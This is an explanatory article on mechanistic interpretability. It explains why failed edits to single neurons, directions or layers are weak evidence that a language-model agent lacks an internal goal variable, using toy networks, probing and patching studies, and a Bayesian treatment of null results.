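# Distributed goal representations and what failed edits to single neurons or directions show

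## Goals as internal variables and the edits used to look for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One of its questions is whether a network that behaves as though it had a goal contains an internal state that sets what it steers towards. Behaviour alone cannot settle this, since many different internal mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. So researchers edit the network by changing some of the numbers inside it while it runs, then check whether it steers towards something else. Often the edit has no effect. How strongly that counts against an internal goal depends on what the edit changed.

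For example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as an agent that has to reach a marked square on a grid. The model receives the grid as text, with A for its own position, G for the marked square and # for walls, and answers with one move at a time (up, down, left or right).

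### Activation states and their axes

A language model turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or, here, one square of the grid) into a long list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers that update it. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation state. The layer and position together, or a set of such pairs, form the site at which a researcher reads or edits it. In GPT-OSS-20B each list has 2,880 entries, and each entry is one neuron. (In networks that solve mazes from pictures, the natural unit is often a channel, a whole map of numbers.)

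A list of numbers is also a point in space. For example, a toy network with two neurons might have the activation state (4, 2), which can be plotted with one neuron per axis. In this network, the later layers send the agent to the eastern square if the sum of the two numbers is positive and to the western square if it is negative. The difference between the numbers represents something else, such as the distance to the nearest wall. If both axes are turned 45 degrees clockwise, the point's coordinates become 2/√2 and 6/√2, which are the difference and the sum, each divided by √2. Turning the axes does not move the point or change its distance from any other point.

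A choice of axes is called a basis, and the neurons are just the basis in which the computer stores the state. A direction is one axis through the space, at any angle to the neuron axes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a weighted sum of neurons. Several directions span a subspace. A researcher can try 2,880 neurons one by one, but can't try all 2 to the power of 2,880 sets of neurons, or all of the infinitely many directions.

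Neurons are a better place to start looking in some parts of a network than in others. Where the network applies a function to each number separately, features are more likely to line up with the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says the neurons there form a privileged basis, but warns that this does not guarantee that features line up with them. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model adds to, has no such basis by design. Rotating it and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate does not change the function the network computes, though *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some preference for the neuron axes still emerges in practice.

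De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how strong that preference is. They matched single neurons in one language model with single neurons in others and found an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 when they rotated the axes at random. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The neuron axes also did much worse than the best rotation the researchers found. Editing a single neuron is therefore a reasonable first attempt, but a goal may not lie along that neuron's axis.

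### What changing a goal should do

A goal variable is an internal state whose value determines which outcome the system steers towards. Changing that value should redirect the system to a new outcome, not merely change its behaviour. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) note that goals combine flexibly with knowledge about the world, which psychologists use to distinguish goals from habits. They move the water in a maze and see whether the rat, with minimal training, stops running to the old place. Similarly, an agent whose goal variable switches from the eastern square to the western one should find a sensible route west, around walls it never had to avoid on the way east. If the agent freezes or walks into walls after an edit, the edit has probably just damaged it.

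Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, applied a similar standard to a language model that writes code. They required a goal to be present before the action starts, to allow different means in different settings, and to persist while the action lasts. They then copied the model's encoding of its next sub-task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, from a run in one programming language into a run in another. The model carried out the copied sub-task in up to 96% of cases, using code that suited the new language. This figure is somewhat generous because a second language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches, but this is the kind of redirection that the definition requires.

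The agent on the grid has a goal (the square marked G), information about where that square is (row 1, column 3), and maybe a plan for getting there (up, right, right). These are easy to confuse, but editing them should have different effects. If a researcher changes the goal from the G to a key, the agent should go for the key on every grid, wherever the key is. If the edit overwrites the location, the agent should walk to one particular empty square, and keep walking there even after the researcher moves the G. Changing the plan might cause only one wrong step, since this agent chooses afresh at every move.

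Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover the location and the plan from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, one classifier reconstructed about 75% of the grid correctly, and another got the next move right 41.5% of the time. After the reasoning, accuracy on the grid fell to 60%, with a notable loss of information about where the goal was, while accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%. Neither classifier measures the aim, and the standard task could not be used to train one that does, because the aim was always the G. The aim can't simply be taken from the instructions either, because on grids with a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

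### Reading a variable

A probe is a classifier that predicts the value of a variable from a network's activation states. A researcher collects states from many runs, labels each with the variable's true value, fits the classifier to these examples, and scores it on runs it has not seen. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that the probe does not interact with the network.

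A probe can show only whether a particular kind of classifier can recover the variable from a particular state. The kind of classifier makes a large difference. On 11-by-11 grids, Arghal and colleagues got 39.1% of squares right with a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, and 75.7% with a small two-layer network. A low score may therefore mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of whether the information is there at all, while a linear probe tests the narrower claim that it is linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends keeping the two claims separate.

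High probe scores can also be misleading, because a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In the two-neuron network, the difference would be a leftover if everything downstream depended only on the sum. A probe would still recover the wall distance perfectly, but editing it would do nothing. A probe can also find the wrong direction for a variable the network does use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that in any finite sample, even an unused direction will correlate slightly with the variable by chance.

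*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Linear probes recovered many task variables from the network's activation states, but removing the directions the probes had found had an effect comparable to removing random directions, and much weaker than intervening on the whole state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits a 2021 method called amnesic probing with making explicit this gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses. Amnesic probing deletes the information a probe has found and measures what the network can still do. The probe's score was an unreliable guide to how much the task depended on that information.

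### Changing a variable

To show that a network uses a variable, one has to intervene. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets the contribution of a unit or direction to zero or to its average over many inputs. Zeroing a unit-length direction $v$ turns the state $h$ into $h - (h \cdot v)v$. Removing the sum from the state (4, 2) leaves (1, −1), which gives the toy agent no basis for choosing between the squares.

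Ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the thing removed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience and note that it addresses whether a network uses a concept, but doesn't describe how. It can also miss a variable that has a backup. Sen Sharma and colleagues identified 122 attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that carried the next sub-task. When they cut those heads off from the task description, the model kept most of its ability to write the right code. That ability dropped sharply only when they cut off a broader set of 250. When they instead cut off all the other heads in the upper layers and left the 122 with access to the task, the model again kept most of its ability. The 122 heads were therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the first experiment by itself would have made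 them look unimportant.

Steering adds a vector to the state, turning $h$ into $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average difference between states from runs that head east and runs that head west. Steering tests whether a push along $v$ can change the behaviour. The result depends on the strength. Adding (−2, −2) to the state (4, 2) leaves the sum positive, so the agent still goes east, while adding (−4, −4) makes the sum negative and sends it west. Geiger and colleagues warn that steering can push a state outside the range that real inputs produce, and can even act on parts of the state that have the same value for every possible input. A researcher who finds such a part has found a useful way to control the network, but has learned little about how the network ordinarily chooses.

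An interchange intervention avoids most of this problem by taking the new value from the network itself. The researcher runs the network on a source input (a grid on which the agent goes west), saves the activation state at some site, then runs it on a base input (a grid on which it goes east) and overwrites part of the state there with the saved one. In symbols, the base state becomes

$$h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

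where $P$ picks out the neuron, direction or subspace to copy. If $P$ picks out everything, the edit is a whole-state swap. The attraction, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, explain, is that the edited part only ever takes values that it would really take on some input. Many papers call the technique activation patching, a term that others stretch to cover ablation and steering as well.

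Suppose the toy network's state on the source input is (−1, −1). Copying only the sum turns the base state (4, 2) into (0, −2). The agent goes west, and the difference, which carries the wall distance, is still 2. Swapping the whole state gives (−1, −1), which also sends the agent west but brings in the wall distance from the source grid. The whole-state swap is a helpful check when a narrower edit has failed, because it tests whether anything at the site carries the choice of square, not just whether one particular direction does.

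### The basis and the site of an edit

Each of these edits is made in a particular basis and at a particular site, so a null result (an edit that does not change the measured behaviour) is primarily a result about that basis and site. The toy network shows how null results can mislead. Copying only the first neuron from the source run changes the state to (−1, 2), with a sum of 1, and copying only the second changes it to (4, −1), with a sum of 3. The agent goes east both times. A researcher who tested every neuron one at a time would get only null results, although the network has a goal variable by construction. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which sum to copy, but researchers can look for it with methods such as distributed alignment search, which learns a suitable rotation of the axes by gradient descent (Laird 2024, *Distributed Alignment Search*).

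An edit can fail because of the layer and token positions it targets, even when the choice of axes cannot be the cause. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the G, so that the best moves differed too, and copied activation states from one run into the other. They tried three layers, one at a time, and four sets of token positions, including the grid itself. The model's move never changed in 456 runs. It did change when they copied all layers at once, at either the grid or the token just before the answer. The choice of axes cannot explain the 456 failures, because each edit replaced the entire state at the chosen layer and positions. The researchers think the information is spread across layers, though they call these experiments preliminary.

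*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes a failure that looks more like the result of editing the wrong directions. In this 2026 study, researchers edited a model's internal state at the last dozen or so tokens of its reasoning, where a probe could easily read how decided the model was about its next action. Steering produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction, and copying a low-dimensional subspace from another run never produced it. Swapping the whole state at the same tokens redirected the action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer, so something in that state did affect the action and the narrower edits had missed it. The probe had measured how decided the model was, which is a different variable from the action it had chosen. The researchers conclude only that the edits they tried do not reliably control the action, and leave open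 whether the model uses the information the probe read.

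## The argument from a failed edit to an absent goal

A null result is a fact about one edit, but "this agent has no goal" is a claim about the whole network, and it takes several assumptions to get from one to the other. For the agent on the grid, the full argument is:

1. If the agent has a goal, some internal variable carries it.
2. If such a variable exists, this edit changes its value.
3. If its value changes, the measured behaviour changes.
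4. The measured behaviour did not change.

Therefore, the agent has no goal.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all four premises are. The behaviour did not change (premise 4), so no goal variable changed (premise 3). The edit would have changed any goal variable the agent had, so the agent has none (premise 2). And an agent without a goal variable has no goal (premise 1).

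The experiment establishes only premise 4. The other premises are assumptions, and if any of them is false, the agent may have a goal despite the null result. Premise 1 requires only that the variable exist somewhere in the network, in some form. Premise 2 is especially demanding because it requires that one specific edit would change that variable, wherever it is and whatever form it takes.

Premise 1 is also open to dispute. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the search for goals in internal states and proposes modelling goal-directedness as emerging from many interacting agents. On that view, a null result is little evidence about whether the agent has a goal, though it may still be evidence about whether the agent has a goal variable.

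### Whether the edit changed the variable

The edit can be in the wrong basis. In the toy network, for example, copying either neuron alone left the sum positive. The next section covers such rotated encodings.

Researchers who edit a direction instead of a neuron often take that direction from a probe, which gives the edit another way to miss the representation it targets. *Pretty Linear Liars* compares directions from ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) and distributed alignment search, which picks the direction by the effect of intervening on it. Ordinary regression can produce a direction that decodes the variable well but has little effect on the network when edited. When the researchers chose the ridge penalty by the effect of interventions, the ridge directions mostly did affect the network, and they were closely aligned with those from distributed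 alignment search. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the reason may just be how the probe was fitted.

An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong site. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested the common practice of steering at whichever layer a probe reads best. The researchers tried to make the writing of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer multimodal model, more joyful, and a separate classifier scored the joy in its output from 0 to 1. Their probes read emotion best at the last layer, but steering there raised the joy score by 0.02, the same as a random direction of equal size. Steering at a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model raised it by 0.15, although the confidence interval just includes zero. Steering at four middle and later layers raised it by 0.55.

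Their explanation is that the last layer comes too late. The word for the target emotion typically became the model's top candidate about five layers before the end, so the output was largely fixed before the last layer. A researcher who used the probe to choose a layer and edited only that one would have found no effect, the same result as with a random control, even though the model's output does depend on the concept. Changing the site does not always help, however. The four-layer edit worked in a second model (+0.42), but in a third, MiniCPM-o-4.5, it raised the joy score by only 0.02. The researchers treat that model as a boundary case and don't have a full explanation.

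The code may also not perform the edit the researcher intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an example while auditing an existing implementation for GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. To switch off one head, the code set a head-sized slice of the attention block's output to zero. But the block has mixed the outputs of all the heads in the layer by then, so the slice contains contributions from all of them. The correct method zeroes the head's output before the mixing. Huang ran both versions on a task in which the model completes a repeated sequence of words. The two versions' estimates of how much each head mattered had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. A null result from the faulty version would therefore have been practically no evidence about the head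 it was meant to switch off.

### Whether the behaviour had to change

An edit that changes its target as intended can still leave the behaviour intact, because something else in the network may be enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) introduces this problem, called overdetermination, with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away, so someone who tests causes by removing them one at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it.

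The equivalent in a network might be two neurons that feed a third, whose output cannot rise above 5. If each of the two contributes 5, removing either one changes nothing, and removing both brings the output down to 0. Mueller argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, so searches that ablate one component at a time probably miss many causes. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push towards the same output usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect. If so, strict overdetermination may be a fairly rare reason for a null result, and a measure too coarse to pick up small effects may be a more common one.

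A looser kind of redundancy may explain why copying a single layer never changed the grid agent's move, while copying all layers at once did. When Arghal and colleagues copied states between grids that called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the copying did not simply break the agent. Perhaps several layers hold copies of the relevant information, and when one layer was edited, the copies in the others were enough to determine the move. This counts against either premise 2 or premise 3, depending on whether "the variable" means one copy or all of them, but the argument fails either way.

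#### Self-repair

In a variation on the bottle example, Billy's rock arrives slightly later, so it matters only if Suzy misses. Philosophers call this preemption, and language models contain something like it. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help write "Mary" as the next word. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

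Researchers call this self-repair, and it complicates testing components one at a time. Such tests make both the main heads and their backups look unimportant, because the backups take over when a main head is removed and do nothing until then. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They could identify the backups only by testing each head again after removing the main three.

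In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like self-repair comes from later neurons that always oppose an earlier signal, even in the intact network, rather than from a response to damage. They call these neurons counterweights. They argue that removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, which looks like another component compensating for the loss.

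To test this, they had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons gradually, with a strength $\lambda$ of 1 for its normal value, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the value it takes on the opposite statement. A backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat for a while and then rise. Instead, the contribution $E_r$ of a later neuron or direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

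$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes regardless of the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. This is decent evidence against a switch, at least on this task. However, the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these counts may not be typical of the networks as a whole.

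Both mechanisms may be real. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on another language model, Pythia-410M, that removed, one by one, ten heads involved in retrieving earlier text. As more heads were removed, other heads increasingly filled in for them, while heads that normally suppress copying nearly stopped doing so. The suppressing heads seem to have responded this way because they had less copying to counteract. The backup heads are harder to explain this way, since blocking only the direct input they receive from the removed heads did not reproduce their response.

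Both accounts undermine premise 3, because in each the network loses a component that matters and the behaviour largely survives. A fully dormant backup can be invisible until something else breaks. A counterweight is easier to anticipate because it is already active, and Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict its strength from the network's weights before running any intervention.

Something similar can happen when a researcher adds a signal instead of removing one. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. They then used the weights of a probe as a steering direction. Steering at one layer did not change the ratings. When they applied probes to the later layers, they found that the effect was present at the edited layer but disappeared within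 a few layers. Steering across layers 7 to 14 produced an effect that lasted to the output.

The researchers conclude that later layers correct for the edit. This is plausible but can't fully explain the failure, because steering at a single layer did work when they used a different direction, the average difference between the states for two contrasting sets of texts. If later layers corrected any change to the model's representation of the story, they should have corrected this one too. Perhaps the later layers hardly use the probe's direction, in which case the null result was at least partly a failure of premise 2. A researcher who had tried only the probe's direction at one layer might have concluded that the model has no internal variable for how happy a story is.

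#### Redundancy without repair

Copying and ablation can also give different results when no part of the network compensates for another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives a case where copying any single component from another run flips the decision, but removing any single component does not. The numbers in his example can be used in the toy network, which sends the agent east if the sum of its two neurons is positive and west if it is negative. Suppose the state is (−½, −½) on the base grid, so the agent goes west, and (1, 1) on the source grid, so it goes east.

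| Edit to the base run | State | Sum | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−½, −½) | −1 | west |
| Copy the first neuron from the source run | (1, −½) | ½ | east |
| Set the first neuron to zero | (0, −½) | −½ | west |

The results are the same for the second neuron. To flip the decision, an edit has to raise the sum by more than 1. Copying a neuron raises it by the difference between its source and base values, which is 1½. Ablation raises it only by the size of the neuron's base value, which is ½. In general, neither amount limits the other, so neither experiment can replace the other. With the state (4, 2) from the previous section, single-neuron copying failed too, so even this tiny network can give different patterns of null results on different inputs.

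Khemais reports signs of the same pattern in a small trained transformer. Copying the state at one site moved the output further than the source run's own value, yet removing that site's contribution from the weights left most of the affected inputs with correct answers. These results are compatible. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful copy shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that it is necessary, because other pathways may also be sufficient. A failed ablation shows only that the component was not necessary for that behaviour on the inputs tested.

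#### Coarse measures

Premise 3 is about measured behaviour, and the measure may be too coarse to detect a change in behaviour. If an edit lowers the grid agent's probability of moving up from 90% to 60%, up is still its most likely move, and a researcher who records only the most likely move will report a null result.

Huang's results show how accuracy can miss the effect of an edit. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the word-copying problems right and 0% of a set of simple addition problems. Its accuracy on the addition problems couldn't fall any further, whatever an edit destroyed, and its accuracy on the copying problems could fall only if an edit made a wrong word more likely than the right one. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. Removing any one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, making the right word about a third less likely. After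 a drop of that size, the right word is often still the most likely one.

A finer measure than the chosen move is not always available. Arghal and colleagues note that once the grid agent has finished its written reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability of almost 1. The probability then adds little information to the move itself.

Whether an edit succeeds also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied a language model that mentions several candidate answers while it reasons and then settles on one. When the researchers replaced the whole state at one layer with a state from another run, the model mentioned the other run's candidate next in 70% of cases. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they did not intervene. The swap apparently changed what the model was about to write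 without changing its conclusion. An edit to the grid agent could similarly change its next step but not its destination, or its destination but not its next step, so a single move is a poor measure of a goal.

### What a successful probe adds

Researchers often run a probe alongside an edit. If the probe can read the goal but the edit has no effect, one might conclude either that the goal is there and the edit missed it, or that the network holds the information but doesn't use it. The probe result alone can't show which is right, because reading a variable can succeed where steering with it fails, and vice versa.

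Wang and colleagues' experiment at the last layer is an example of reading without steering. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports others from two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe distinguished vision from language with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but interventions had an effect only in a small part of the network, with the strongest at layer 5. The probe's accuracy therefore could not be used to identify the layer that mattered. In part of the other model, BAGEL, a probe could read the distinction at some layers, but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

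It may be more surprising that steering can work where reading fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering and reading in six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. To steer, he took the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt, and added it to the activations when there were no examples. To read, he applied the model's final output step to the intermediate layers and checked whether the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. He counted either method as a success if it worked more than 10% of the time.

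| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer readable** | 58 | 3 |
| **Answer not readable** | 10 | 1 |

In one of the ten cases, steering made Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital 88% of the time, although the right answer was readable at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Nadaf then tried a more powerful probe, a small neural network, which recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. He could not read it in the other five with any method he tried.

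These numbers probably exaggerate the gap a little, since Nadaf reports steering at whichever strength and layer worked best. The two methods may also have targeted different variables. He was trying to read the answer (Paris), while the steering vector seems to carry something closer to the instruction (name the capital). When he converted the vectors into words, they were mostly gibberish, even for tasks on which steering worked over 90% of the time. The same could easily happen with goals. An edit might replace the G with the key at a layer where the next move is not yet readable because later layers compute it. So a failed probe for the next move and a failed edit together are weaker evidence against a goal than they seem.

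A successful probe adds more when the test it passed was more demanding. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three standards. Weak decodability means the probe works on new inputs of the kind it was trained on. Strong decodability means it still works, without retraining, after a researcher changes the input. Steerability means editing the state changes the model's actions as a real change in the variable would. For the grid agent, a weak result would be a probe that locates the G on new random grids. A strong result would be a probe that still locates the G after someone moves it and changes nothing else on the grid. Steerability would require the agent to walk to wherever the edited state places the G.

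Even a strongly decodable variable may be a leftover that the model doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such variables epiphenomenal. But a successful probe does show that the site contains information about the variable, so the edit didn't fail because that information was missing. This makes it somewhat more likely that the model has a goal variable which the edit missed.

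### How far a null result should move the odds

Null results are still evidence that a goal is absent. Their strength depends on how often the test would detect a goal if there were one.

Suppose a researcher thinks a network is as likely to have a goal variable as not. Suppose also that the test never detects a goal variable in a network without one. Out of 200 such networks, 100 have a goal variable. If the test detects a goal variable 30% of the time, it misses 70 of them. Those 70 networks produce null results, as do the 100 without a goal variable, so a network with a null result still has a 70 in 170 chance of having one, or 41%. If the test detects a goal variable 90% of the time, the chance is 10 in 110, or 9%.

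In general, if $p$ is the probability of a goal before the test and $d$ is the detection rate, then

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

The detection rate $d$ combines premises 2 and 3. If the edit has a 50% chance of changing the variable, and the behaviour has a 60% chance of visibly changing when the variable does, the detection rate is 50% × 60% = 30%. The test is therefore weak, even though neither premise is very unlikely. The valid argument at the start of this section is the special case in which both premises are certain, so $d$ is 100% and a null result reduces the probability of a goal to zero.

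At the other extreme, a test that never detects anything leaves the probability at 50%, where it started. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a case close to this. An experiment that steered along a direction taken from a probe, run before the swaps of whole states, failed a check set in advance on whether the apparatus worked. The paper calls the outcome uninterpretable and draws no conclusion from it. This seems right, since without a working apparatus there was no reason to think the detection rate was above zero.

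The starting probability also matters. Someone who is 90% confident that the agent has a goal variable, perhaps because it reliably heads for whatever the instructions name, should still be 86% confident after a null result from the 30% test. A null result is weaker evidence if the test can also give false alarms, where an edit changes the behaviour of a network without a goal, for example by damaging it. If this happens in 10% of such networks, the 41% becomes 44%.

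A successful probe raises the probability that the network has a goal. Suppose that a probe succeeds on 90% of networks with a goal variable and on 60% of those without one, where it picks up leftover information, and that these rates don't depend on the result of the edit. Of the 170 networks with null results, the probe then succeeds on 63 with a goal and 60 without. The probability of a goal is back up to 51%, so in this example the probe and the null result roughly cancel out. The 90% and 60% are made up, and the real rates would depend on the variable. For instance, the location of the G is part of the input, so a probe would probably find it in many agents whether or not they have a goal.

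It might seem that a weak test is fine as long as one repeats it often enough. If each edit had its own independent 30% chance of detecting a real goal, ten null results in a row would bring the probability down to about 3%. But edits of the same kind tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose that 60% of the ways in which a network might encode a goal escape every single-neuron edit, and that each edit has a 75% chance of detecting any of the others. A single edit then still detects a real goal 30% of the time (75% of 40%), but repeating it helps much less:

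| Null results in a row | Probability of a goal if edits fail independently | Probability of a goal if 60% of encodings escape every edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 14% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 37.5% |

Of the 100 networks with a goal, 60 will produce null results however many neurons the researcher tries, so the probability of a goal cannot fall below 60 in 160, or 37.5%. The first two or three single-neuron edits provide almost all the evidence that such edits can provide. Editing all 2,880 neurons at a site one by one would look far more thorough but would leave the probability about the same.

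Arghal and colleagues' 456 null results probably have this structure. Each run changed only one layer, so if the relevant information is spread across layers, all the runs had the same limitation, and the last few hundred added very little evidence to the first few.

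## Distributed encoding: variables that no single neuron or direction contains

Single-neuron edits fail in the toy network because its goal variable is the sum of two neurons. Researchers have expected to find variables like this since the 1980s. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) trace the idea to two works from 1986, one by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart and the other by Paul Smolensky. They say a key lesson of that period was that gradient descent tends to encode each concept across many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Smolensky described such encodings as directions, meaning weighted sums of the neuron axes.

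For an exact definition, take an activation state $h$ with units $h_1, \ldots, h_n$. A variable $V$ has a local encoding if one unit fixes its value, so that $V = g(h_i)$ for some function $g$. It has a distributed encoding if the state as a whole fixes its value but no single unit does. What a researcher has to edit depends on the form of the encoding:

| Encoding | What fixes $V$ | Toy example | What to edit |
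|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One unit, $g(h_i)$ | A neuron that is positive for east | That neuron |
| Along a direction | One weighted sum, $g(u \cdot h)$ | The sum of two neurons | The component along $u$ |
| In a subspace | Several weighted sums together, $g(Ph)$ | A compass heading | All the directions at once |
| Non-linear | No subspace that holds $V$ separately | One digit of a number | Depends on the current state |

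### A rotated variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Their network receives two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. The obvious algorithm keeps one internal variable for $p$ and another for $q$, then combines them. The network has two neurons, but each is a mixture of the inputs, rotated by 20 degrees:

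$$h_1 = p\cos 20° - q\sin 20° = 0.94p - 0.34q$$

$$h_2 = p\sin 20° + q\cos 20° = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

| $p$, $q$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

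All four answers are right. Suppose a researcher tests whether $h_1$ carries $p$, using (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. If $h_1$ carried $p$, copying its value from the source run into the base run should change the answer to "true", because both inputs would then be true. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false". Copying $h_2$ gives −0.34 + 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.86, which is also "false".

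Turning the axes back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$$

These undo the mixing, so $y_1$ equals $p$ and $y_2$ equals $q$. Copying $y_1$ from the source turns the base coordinates (0, 1) into (1, 1). The neuron values are then (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, so the network's answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative conclusion spurious because it depended on an arbitrary choice of basis.

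The new coordinates also show why copying $h_1$ failed. The edited state (0.60, 0.94) corresponds to $p$ = 0.88 and $q$ = 0.68. The edit moved $p$ most of the way from 0 to 1, but it also reduced $q$ by about a third. Either the shortfall in $p$ or the drop in $q$ would have been enough to keep the answer at "false".

The result also depends on which source the researcher picks. The source (1, 0) has $h_1$ = 0.94, and copying it gives 0.94 + 0.94 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true". Since $p$ is 1 in both sources, a neuron that carried only $p$ would have the same effect both times. Someone who tried only (1, 0) would wrongly conclude that $h_1$ carries $p$.

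A large edit to a single neuron can mislead in the same way. Setting $h_1$ to 1.34 on the base input gives 0.48, which counts as "true". But $h_1$ never exceeds 0.94 on a real input, and the edit works by raising $p$ to 1.58 and lowering $q$ to 0.42.

Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, but training can produce the same situation. They trained a network to look at two pairs of objects and say whether the pairs are alike, meaning both match or neither does. It solved the task perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard later wrote that no sets of neurons in this network corresponded to the variables of the natural algorithm ("the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches"), but that after a learned rotation, subspaces of the same layer corresponded to them in every interchange intervention.

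### Editing a neuron that mixes variables

Copying $h_1$ changed both $p$ and $q$ because $h_1$ is a function of both. Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of intervention an ambiguous manipulation in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their simplified example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, HDL cholesterol prevents it, and researchers, unaware of the two types, measure only total cholesterol. The researchers then ask what happens if they set the total to "medium".

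The question has no single answer because a medium total cholesterol could mean high LDL and low HDL, or low LDL and high HDL. In the example's made-up numbers, the probability of heart disease is 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. A randomised trial would still produce one number, and nobody could tell from the trial that this number depended on how the treatment worked.

The trial could even find almost no effect when the effect in each half of it was large. Suppose half the participants reach a medium total cholesterol through high LDL and half through high HDL. Then 45% of them get heart disease, compared with about 48% of the untreated population in Spirtes and Scheines's numbers.

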